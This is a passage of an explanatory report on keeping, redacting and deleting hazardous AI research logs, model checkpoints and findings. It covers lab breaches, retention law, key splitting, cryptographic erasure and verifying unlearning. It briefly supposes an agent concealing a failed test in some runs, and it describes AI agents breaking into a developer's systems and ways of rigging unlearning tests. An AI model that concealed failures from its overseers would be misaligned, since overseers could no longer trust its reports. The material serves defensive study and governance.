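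The group could send prompts to the model and reportedly used it regularly, though not for cyberattacks. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, reports that the group had three people and that Anthropic has revoked their access. None of the accounts describes anyone copying the weights or opening the documents behind Anthropic's ledger of flaws. But people who can use such a model can ask it to find flaws again, so they may not need the documents.

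The leaked naming habits are a small example of how harmless details can combine to give someone access. They were of little use without a contractor's login, and someone with only the login might not have found the model.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October, Cathedral, a new security company, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic says the researchers spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before they turned to business software from other companies. The agents then found a way to sensitive information in less than 12 hours, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

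The researchers reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages, contact details for customers and partners, and some basic account records. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), some of the messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach source code, weights or users' conversations with Claude. That list did not include research logs or datasets.

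The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating and of hiding some of what it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both have an interest in how the incident is seen, since Cathedral sells security tools and benefits if it looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Washington Post's request and thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

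Tangermann (2026) writes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Detection worked reasonably well, but a short finding could still have leaked within the first minute.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Also in October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Staff had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the engineer had no permission to use the room and had asked a workplace software tool many questions about meeting rooms and calendars.

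OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The public does not know what the recorder picked up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the recorder's contents were encrypted, that it had been in place for about two days, and that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

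As far as the public knows, no one reached the weights in any of these cases. Access came through a contractor's account, a vendor's software and, allegedly, an employee with a recorder. Two of these routes led to ordinary conversations, where staff discuss what their models have found. Similarly, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Three known incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and they would not include a spy who copied weights unnoticed. They do suggest that text in everyday business tools is easier to reach than a model in a guarded data centre, so any estimate of how often logs leak should be higher than the estimate for weights.

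### Information that is secret from the start

Most of the controls above depend on who paid for the research or owns the files, but two older bodies of American law apply based on what the information is about.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, *Restricted Data* means all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to mark a document first. Read literally, the definition applies whether the data come from a government physicist, a student or an AI agent.

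The government has rarely tried to use this power on private work. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether applying the law this way is constitutional. In 2001 the Energy Department classified privately produced information about a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed.

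There appears to be no public case of the government treating an AI's output as Restricted Data. Its involvement so far has mostly been technical. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and in 2025 the two announced a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. The classifier checks what users ask a chatbot, not a company's stored research logs.

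The law would be awkward to apply to logs. A company can't easily tell whether its agent has rediscovered a nuclear secret, because the detailed guides to what is secret are often classified themselves. The most serious penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply only to someone who intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has good reason to believe that either will happen. A company that unknowingly stores such a result would probably not meet that test, but it could be in a difficult position once someone recognised it.

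### Export controls

Export rules affect many more ordinary companies. The State Department controls *technical data*, meaning information needed to design, make, operate or repair military items, and the Commerce Department controls technology for many goods with both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled information to a foreign citizen usually counts as an export, even in an American office, so a company may need a licence before letting a foreign employee open a particular log.

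Export controls work almost in reverse to publication review. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt published information, so the unpublished log behind a journal article may be controlled even when the article is exempt.

The rules make no exception for machine-produced information. The State Department's list defines some nerve agents by chemical family, so a new molecule from a drug-search agent could belong to a listed family even though nobody has made it. A bare structure with a predicted toxicity score still might not count as technical data, because it doesn't explain how to make the compound. If the liver-drug compound belongs to no listed family, its toxicity alone would not make the list apply to it.

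In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed export controls on the unpublished weights of very large models. The rule was based on the amount of computing used in training, regardless of what the model had learned, so it would not have covered a small model fine-tuned on data about poisons. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. There is no well-known case of officials enforcing either export controls or the Restricted Data rules against the contents of an AI agent's logs.

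Both departments generally let a company send or store unclassified controlled data abroad without a licence if the data stay encrypted from end to end, the company keeps the key from outsiders and it avoids certain countries. A team can use this exemption for logs that it only stores in a foreign data centre. The exemption is much harder to use if an agent running in that data centre needs to read the logs, because the agent has to decrypt them there.

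## Reasons and duties to keep the records

The logs, tables and old models that contain a hazardous finding are often the only evidence of how the project came across it, and several laws require companies to keep part of that evidence. A company that deleted these files as soon as each project ended, to prevent leaks, could lose the evidence too.

### What the records are for

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept the agents' trajectories. An investigator needs to establish what each agent knew, what it did next and whether anyone could have stopped it. An agent's final answer contains almost none of this information.

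Old records also help developers find rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent conceals a failed test in one run out of 1,000. A developer who has kept 100 runs has about a 10% chance of having an example to study. For 3,000 runs the chance is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that as developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, people may struggle to verify the overseers. People can check the overseers against the original records. The document's ten principles for managing the risks of agents include auditability and least privilege, which are compatible if a full record exists but few people can open it.

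More logging does not always produce better evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures because these come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it. A record of who approved what is also much safer to keep than a tool call that contains a molecule's structure.

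Scientists need records to repeat a calculation and to settle who deserves credit for it. American patent law recognises only human inventors, so a company may have to show what its chemists contributed and what the agent did. When agents build on one another's models, as in Athanor, nobody could divide the credit without a record of which earlier models each one was built on.

The last reason is to warn people. Suppose the liver-drug company sends a relative of the poisonous compound to an outside laboratory, and a year later a toxicologist discovers that the whole chemical family is dangerous. The company can warn the laboratory only if it can still tell which compounds belong to that family, which requires their structures. For most of the other purposes, a description without the dangerous detail would usually be enough.

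### European law

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and notice risks. Providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, according to the technology company Flux Point Studios.

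None of these logging rules applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, governments gave final approval in June 2026 to amendments under which the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July.

Much research falls outside the EU AI Act. *Article 2* exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with its output. It also exempts research and testing on any AI system before release, except tests in real-world conditions. A chemist who uses a general commercial model doesn't get the first exemption, because the Act covers other systems used for research. But drug discovery is not on the high-risk list, so the chemist's company would still have no duty to log under Article 12.

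Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies when a developer uses its own unreleased model. The Act covers providers who put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use unless the developer built and uses the system only for scientific research. The European Commission tells the public that research before a system's release on the market is exempt, but this doesn't settle whether months of everyday use inside a company count as research.

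Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. They can meet these duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must keep descriptions of the model, its safeguards and its evaluations, including results, for at least ten years after release. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

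Under the Code, signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any trajectory that materially affected their view of a risk. The Code doesn't require them to keep every trajectory. If a model explained how to make a poison during a test, the developer may have to include that trajectory in its report, and the AI Office would then hold another copy.

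### American law and grant rules

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires developers to publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

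New York's law is nearly the same on this point. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same five-year rule and the same limits on model size and revenue, with an exemption for accredited universities doing academic research. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. An earlier text would have made developers keep their full safety protocol while a model was in use and for five years afterward, but the New York State Senate bill that amended the law repealed and replaced that text.

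Both laws concern documents that developers publish, not the logs behind them. They also apply only to very large models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with four billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, which is a lot for a model of that size, this gives

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{24}$$

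or about a hundredth of the threshold. A small model fine-tuned on toxicity data would be far below it, however dangerous the data.

NIH generally requires grant recipients to keep financial records and other records relevant to the grant for three years after the final financial report. If a lawsuit or audit begins in that time, they must keep the records until it is over.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What they keep | For how long | Start |
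|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging articles | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Model documentation; incident records | Ten years after release; five years | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | January 2026 |
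| RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | Five years | January 2027 |
| NIH grant rules | Grant recipients | Records pertinent to the grant | Usually three years | In force |

None of these rules sets a different retention period for hazardous content. The two state laws come closest, but they only let a developer withhold a dangerous passage from the public, and the developer must then keep that passage for five years. The Code similarly lets signatories cut sensitive material from published summaries, but the AI Office gets the full report unless national security law requires redactions. California limits access to developers' reports on the risks of internal use to state staff who need them, and exempts those reports from public records requests.

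The liver-drug company probably has no duty under any of the five. Its system is not high-risk, its model is small and it takes no federal money. Drug regulators require records of formal safety studies, but an early computer search isn't one. The company can therefore mostly decide what to keep, unless someone sues it.

### The order against OpenAI

A court can quickly take that freedom away, as one did to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that chats deleted by users might contain evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The order did not affect some business and education customers, including those whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their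 data.

OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In January 2026, Stein also upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order lasted 136 days. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so at any time it holds about 30 days' worth of chats that are waiting for erasure. If users deleted chats at a steady rate, the stock would have grown to

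$$30 + 136 = 166 \text{ days' worth}$$

or about five and a half times the usual amount. The judges were weighing evidence of copying against cost and privacy, and nobody sorted the chats by danger. Any hazardous result that a user had produced with ChatGPT and then deleted would have stayed on OpenAI's servers with the rest.

A drug company in a patent dispute could face a similar order covering its agents' logs. American courts can penalise a company that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. The duty to keep it usually begins when the company can foresee a lawsuit. A company can ask the court to limit who sees a dangerous passage, but it should not redact the only original without the court's permission.

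### How long developers keep conversations

AI developers publish how long they keep their customers' conversations. These were the main periods at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Ordinary conversations | Conversations flagged or chosen for review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Erased within 30 days of deletion by the user | May be kept longer for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Erased within 30 days of deletion; up to five years if the user allows training on them | Up to two years for text that breaks its rules; up to seven for the safety scores |
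| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Anthropic could keep a flagged conversation about 24 times as long as an ordinary deleted one. This is sensible because staff need old violations to recognise repeat offenders and improve their filters, but the conversations kept longest are also the most likely to contain something dangerous. Anthropic's arrangement for the scores is a more useful model for research records. The company keeps the text for two years and the *metadata* for seven. Metadata describe a file without including its contents, so they are much less hazardous.

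These periods apply to customers. There appears to be no comparable public schedule for the logs of the companies' own research agents.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It said, among other reasons, that researchers can still learn from old models and that the models might have morally relevant preferences.

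The pledge also covers models that Anthropic deploys for "significant internal use" from then on. It therefore probably includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used heavily to search for software flaws. It probably doesn't include a model that a team trains for a single experiment, such as one fine-tuned to be dangerous, or the checkpoints saved during training. But Anthropic did not define "significant", so it is unclear whether the pledge covers a research model that many employees use. The pledge does not cover training data or agent logs.

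The gap is convenient for hazardous findings, because Anthropic has not promised to keep most of the models most worth deleting. It would be a problem if a released model turned out to have memorised something dangerous. Anthropic could withdraw the model and release a clean replacement, but it would have to keep the old weights indefinitely. Even with a 0.1% chance of theft each year, a single copy has about a 5% chance of being stolen within 50 years.

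### Keeping the evidence with less of the hazard

A company that has recognised a hazardous finding can keep most of the evidence without leaving the finding in every file. It can do so in four steps:

1. Record a hash of each log entry, along with its time, author and type.
2. Replace the dangerous passage in the working files with a label.
3. Encrypt one copy of the original and divide the key among several people.
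4. Write down why access is restricted, and set a date to reconsider.

The hashes need some care. If the company hashes a whole log as one file, removing a single line changes the hash, and nobody can then check the rest. It should instead hash each entry *e* separately, together with a random string *r* that prevents guessing, and link the results in a chain:

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, e_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

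The double bar means joining two strings. To redact entry 50, the company removes *e*₅₀ and *r*₅₀ from the log but leaves *c*₅₀. Anyone can still recompute the chain and confirm that nobody has changed the other entries. When someone opens the sealed original, its hash should match *c*₅₀. The company also needs to give the latest *h* to an outsider from time to time, since otherwise it could rewrite the whole chain. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a simpler published list of file hashes for the same purpose.

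The label, such as "compound A", should be the same everywhere so that a reader can follow the compound from one agent to the next. The company also has to remove details that reveal the structure, which may include the compound's exact mass and the list of changes that failed to make it safer.

Splitting the key means that no single person can open the sealed copy. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any two of three people can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7, and arithmetic wraps round at 11 as hours do at 12. The company picks a secret random step, say 3, and adds it once for the first person, twice for the second and three times for the third:

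$$7 + 3 = 10, \qquad 7 + 6 = 13 \rightarrow 2, \qquad 7 + 9 = 16 \rightarrow 5$$

The first two people hold 10 and 2. The difference is −8, which wraps round to 3, so they subtract 3 from 10 and get 7. The first person alone has only the 10, which fits every possible key equally well. Real keys are far larger, but the method is the same.

This protects against loss as well as theft. If each person has a 5% chance of losing their share, and their losses are independent, the chance that at least two are lost is

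$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

and the same sum applies to theft. With one undivided key in one person's hands, both risks would be 5%.

### A written reason for the restriction

For the fourth step, Navaie proposes a form with five parts, and a restriction that lacks any of them should not get approval. The liver-drug company might fill it in like this:

| Part | Possible entry |
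|---|---|
| Threat model | An insider or intruder could copy the structure and try to have the poison made |
| Plausibility and size of the harm | Toxicity predicted but not measured; no known way to make it; many deaths possible if the prediction is right |
| Feasibility of mitigation | A label can replace the structure in text and tables, but not in weights |
| Level of disclosure | Controlled access for vetted people under an agreement |
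| Date or condition for review | In 12 months, or when tests of the old and new models are finished |

The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would make the decision together and sign it. They would publish a short notice with the level of disclosure, the kinds of artifact withheld, the review date and their own names. Anyone could challenge the restriction. A new committee would then review it, and at least half its members would be new to the case. Otherwise, a company could hide evidence of its own negligence by calling it hazardous.

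Navaie designed the procedure for safety researchers who withhold something from publication, so using it for a drug company's archive extends it beyond its original purpose. No one has shown that it works. In a trial, Navaie scored eight published papers against a broader set of standards but did not test a restriction decision. The public notice also creates an attention hazard, because anyone who reads it learns that a particular company has a chemical structure worth hiding and learns the names of people who know about it. The company could reasonably file the notice with a regulator or an outside trustee instead. A committee can't meet for each of 100,000 molecules, so it would have to approve rules for whole categories.

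Navaie's main concern is wider release, but the committee should also use the review to ask whether to keep the sealed copy if nobody has needed it by then.

### What an investigator would lose

These steps would change the twenty copies as follows:

| Where the compound was | Copies before | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Four trajectories, each in three places | 12 | The same files, with "compound A" in place of the structure |
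| Candidate table and its two copies | 3 | The same tables, with a label and a broad toxicity band |
| Checkpoints | 5 | Hashes, ancestry, training settings and test results; the weights are gone |
| Sealed package | 0 | One encrypted file with the original passages and the table row |

The company would hold one copy instead of twenty. If each copy has a 1% chance of compromise each year, the earlier formula gives a five-year risk of about 5%, down from 63%, and the split key should lower it further. This assumes that the company also finds the compound in caches, search indexes and backups.

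An investigator could still see which agent found the compound first, how the others learned of it, who opened the files and whether anyone raised an alarm. Two keyholders could supply the exact structure, probably within about a day. That delay would rarely matter in a dispute over credit, but it could matter a great deal if a laboratory worker had just been poisoned. The company therefore needs keyholders it can reach at night.

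After redaction, an investigator could no longer search the ordinary files for close relatives of the compound, and might miss one that the redactors had failed to label. The twelve original trajectory files also served as a check on one another, because an agent that altered one copy would have left the others intact. The investigator would now have to rely on the hash chain, which can show that someone altered an entry but can't restore it. If the redactors made a mistake before sealing the original, the evidence might be lost.

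Deleting the checkpoints would be the biggest loss, because a hash can't be used to run new tests on a deleted model. An investigator who later wanted to know whether the old model had offered the poison to colleagues who asked for something harmless would have only the saved test results to rely on. A company that expects such questions could also seal one checkpoint. It would then hold two copies, and the five-year risk would be about 10%.

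All of this works only for a finding that somebody has recognised. For unrecognised findings, the main protection is a limit on how long files are kept, so each file should have a purpose and an end date from the day the project creates it.

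## Deleting the artifacts and proving it

Once a file reaches its end date, somebody has to delete it, and a regulator, a partner or the company's own management may want proof. Engineers know how to delete data from a disk. Proving that the data is gone from a trained model is harder than proving it is gone from a disk, and proving that no copy exists anywhere is harder still.

### What deleting a file does

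A computer keeps an index of where each file sits on the disk. The ordinary delete command usually removes only the file's entry in this index. The contents stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space, and recovery software can often read them before that happens.

The standard American reference on stronger methods is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), known as SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In the public draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three levels of protection:

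- *Clear* usually means overwriting every location the user can reach, which stops someone with ordinary software.
- *Purge* uses the drive's own erase commands, or a strong magnetic field on some older drives. It should defeat even a state-of-the-art laboratory, and the drive may remain usable.
- *Destroy* means melting, burning or dissolving the drive, so that nobody can use it again.

Overwriting works poorly on flash memory, which most modern drives use, because these drives hold spare space that the user can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space offers the user 900, so overwriting all 900 could leave 124 gigabytes (12% of the drive) untouched. Some organisations used to overwrite disks up to 39 times, which the draft advises against because it adds very little protection. Shooting a hole through a drive leaves parts of it readable, and data are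 now stored so densely that even shredding is suitable only for the least sensitive material.

*Cryptographic erasure* makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second however large the file. It may be the only workable option for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks. According to NIST's announcement of the final guidelines (2025), the new revision has more guidance on cryptographic erasure, including when an organisation may rely on keys kept outside the drive, but refers readers to outside standards for most other techniques.

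A thief who has the encrypted file but not a 256-bit key must try half of all possible keys on average. At a billion billion guesses a second, this would take

$$\frac{2^{255}}{10^{18}} \approx 6 \times 10^{58} \text{ seconds}$$

The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But the encrypted file still exists, and a thief who has copied it can wait in case someone finds a flaw in the cipher.

### One key for each run

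The company searching for a liver drug could prepare for deletion by giving each agent's run its own key:

1. When run *i* starts, the software creates a random key *K*ᵢ.
2. It encrypts the trajectory *T*ᵢ before writing anything to disk:

$$C_i = \text{Enc}(K_i, T_i)$$

3. It stores the encrypted file *C*ᵢ on the agent's machine, in the archive and in the backup.
4. It keeps *K*ᵢ in a separate key store.
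5. On the end date, the company destroys *K*ᵢ.

Each of the four trajectories is stored in three places, which makes twelve files, but only four keys are needed. Destroying a trajectory's key makes all three copies unreadable at once, including the backup, and leaves the other runs intact. Nobody has to know what the trajectory contains, so the method also works on findings nobody has noticed. But encryption has to begin when the run starts. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if sensitive data may have reached the disk before encryption was switched on.

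Destroying a single key would not remove the poisonous compound, because it appears in all four trajectories. Destroying all four keys would deal with twelve of the twenty copies and leave the three tables and five checkpoints. Other readable copies may exist as well:

| What survives | How it arises | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext cache | Software decrypts a log for an agent and saves the readable version | Encrypt the cache under the run's key, or empty it when the run ends |
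| Key backup | A routine backup of the key store includes the key | Give key backups a short life and count it as part of the deletion time |
| Exported excerpt | A chemist pastes the structure into a presentation | Record exports and give them end dates too |
| Trained model | The team fine-tuned a model on the decrypted run | Trace the model and decide separately what to do with it |

Key backups are easy to forget. If the company keeps them for 35 days, a key it destroys on 1 March is recoverable until 5 April. An administrator who restores the key store after a fault in that period could bring back every recently deleted run without noticing. Keeping fewer backups would reduce this risk but make the company more likely to lose a key it still needs.

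If the company has split the key to its sealed copy of the compound among three people, at least two of them must destroy their shares. The company then has to trust that neither kept a copy.

### Three claims about deletion

After all this work, the company might claim that it has erased a disk, that its model no longer shows the finding, or that no copy exists anywhere. People often treat these as the same claim, but a company can erase a disk while the file survives in a backup, or retrain a model while the old weights are still on someone's laptop. Each claim needs different evidence:

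| Claim | Best available evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We erased this disk" | A signed certificate, a proof of erasure or a statement from a secure chip | Copies made before the erasure |
| "This model no longer shows the finding" | Tests of its answers, retraining tests, a look at its internal calculations or a proof of how the company trained it | Untested prompts and the old weights |
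| "No copy exists anywhere" | Complete records, inspections and testimony | Any copy that nobody recorded or mentioned |

### Proving that a disk is empty

Organisations usually document erasure with a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording the device's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. The certificate shows that someone dealt with that device, but not that the organisation found every device it needed to erase.

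A *proof of secure erasure* requires less trust in the person who signs off on the deletion. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. A checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory. The device must then compute a short code from all the data, using the last part as the key. Because it can't start computing until the key arrives, it has to store all the data, which leaves no room for its old contents.

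Suppose the device secretly keeps *s* bits of old data. It then lacks room for *s* bits of the random data and has to guess them, with a chance of success of about

$$2^{-s}$$

Keeping five characters, or 40 bits, would leave it less than one chance in a trillion. This account is simplified, and the original protocol has only an informal security argument.

The device could also cheat by having another computer store the random data and work out the answer, which would let the device keep its old files. Most protocols therefore assume that the device is cut off from the network. The protocol in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the device's connection to a helper is relatively slow, and the checker measures how quickly the device replies. However, this method proves the erasure of less of the memory. In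 Gil-Pons and colleagues' example of a device with eight kilobytes of memory, 71 timed exchanges prove that about 90% of the memory was erased, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that a cheat succeeds.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. They found the method practical, though slow devices could take several seconds. But it is designed to remove malicious software from cheap connected gadgets, not to prevent laboratory recovery of erased data. A company would also have to prove the true size of each drive's memory, including the spare space. Even a perfect proof of erasure wouldn't rule out copies made beforehand.

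Secure hardware can help with that last problem if the company uses it from the start. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that hides data from the rest of the machine. The chip can also use a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it is running. If only approved programs in such chips can ever decrypt a file, and they don't release the decrypted contents, destroying the decryption key inside the chips should leave no readable copy.

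*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this protection does not yet extend to work spread over several AI chips, so it suits small checks better than training the largest models. The drug company might need only one chip, because a model with four billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up eight gigabytes and fits easily. The company would still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken into the chip.

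### Proving that a model has forgotten

The second claim is about behaviour, so the obvious check is to ask the model. Suppose a tester sends *n* random prompts and the compound never appears. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives, for large *n*,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives 3,000 answers without revealing the hazardous knowledge, the tester can be 95% confident that it reveals that knowledge in less than about 0.1% of answers to prompts of that kind. But an attacker will choose other prompts, and a dishonest company can rig the test.

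Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* how easy it is to rig deletion tests. In one of their attacks, the model stays unchanged, but a small program recognises the deleted examples when a tester submits them and returns answers typical of examples the model has never seen. In another, the company retrains only the last layer, so the model still processes the deleted material as before. With these attacks, the model passed existing tests of its answers about 97% of the time.

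Their own check compares the model's internal activations before and after unlearning, looking for four kinds of change, such as a change in an example's neighbours among the model's internal representations. At least two of these changes must be clearly stronger for the deleted data than for similar data the model was supposed to keep. The check was correct in 95% to 99% of cases and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

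Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so nobody knows how well this would work on a language model that has learned a molecule's structure. The checker also needs the original model and the deleted data, so the company would have to let an outsider use what it wants to destroy.

A *zero-knowledge proof of unlearning* could avoid showing the dataset and model to anyone. The company publishes hash-like commitments to both, retrains without the deleted rows, and proves that it did the calculation correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *zkUnlearner*. Proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds.

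The network in that test had four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, or about 40 parameters. The drug company's model has 100 million times as many. Proving time also rises in proportion to the number of steps, so 100,000 steps would take about 26 hours even for the test network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes another system that proves a training step for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second, but concludes that such proofs are still feasible only for limited models.

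Models are usually trained on small batches of data, and a dishonest trainer can also look for batches of permitted data that change the weights almost exactly as the deleted data would. The trainer can then prove every step honestly and still get a model much like the old one. Wang and colleagues make this harder by choosing the batches with verifiable random numbers. They can also detect near-duplicates of the deleted data, but leave open what to do about them. They acknowledge that the method doesn't stop a trainer from secretly passing the data to someone else. A proof that the new model is clean also doesn't show that the company deleted the old one.

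Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the field is trying to prove the wrong thing and should instead set a statistical limit on how often a deployed model gives an unwanted answer, whatever data it learned from. A model can produce data it was never trained on, as MegaSyn did with VX. Such a limit makes sense for a service whose owner controls the prompts and filters, but much less once outsiders can retrain the weights.

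### Proving that no copy is left

In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers whether governments could still restrain AI after someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting the model would not settle the matter, Barnett argues, because other countries could not be sure that every copy had gone. He calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem and gives several reasons:

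- The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file.
- Training puts copies on many chips at once and saves numerous checkpoints.
- Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring a chip's physical signals, such as its power use.
- The developer may be the one trying to keep a copy, and has far better access than an outside thief.

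A one-terabyte checkpoint fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that saved one every six hours during a 90-day training run would create 360 checkpoints, and an inspector would have to account for each one and every copy of it. Barnett thinks that if the weights have already leaked, the authorities may be able to stop a small group from spreading them further, but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

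Barnett's argument is strongest for rival states, each of which has a reason to cheat and expects the other to cheat. A company that only wants to satisfy itself can rely on honest staff and its own records. But the compound's structure would fit on a scrap of paper, and many findings are similarly small, so the difficulty he describes for weights is worse for them.

Evidence can still make a hidden copy less likely. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that one exists, and a search would find it nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

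$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

A second, independent search that also finds nothing would reduce the chance that an artifact remains to about 0.25%. These numbers are invented, and two searches by the same people would probably miss the same places.

Studies of how countries could verify an AI agreement reach more hopeful conclusions, mostly because they address an easier task. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine whether inspectors could detect forbidden uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They propose six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research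 advances substantially, but that the three human layers could start with little preparation.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that verification is feasible if governments want it enough, and that physical inspections could often replace technology that isn't ready. But they consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights from ever leaving one closely watched data centre.

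Neither approach would catch a small model on a laptop, because chips are large, expensive and made by few companies, and files are not. The measures based on people are probably the most useful for deletion, since an employee who knows about a hidden copy can report it without any new technology, although they work less well when only one person knows.

### Orders to destroy models

Regulators already order companies to delete models, usually because of how the companies obtained or used people's data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done so several times:

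| Company | Year of order | Reason | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It collected Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
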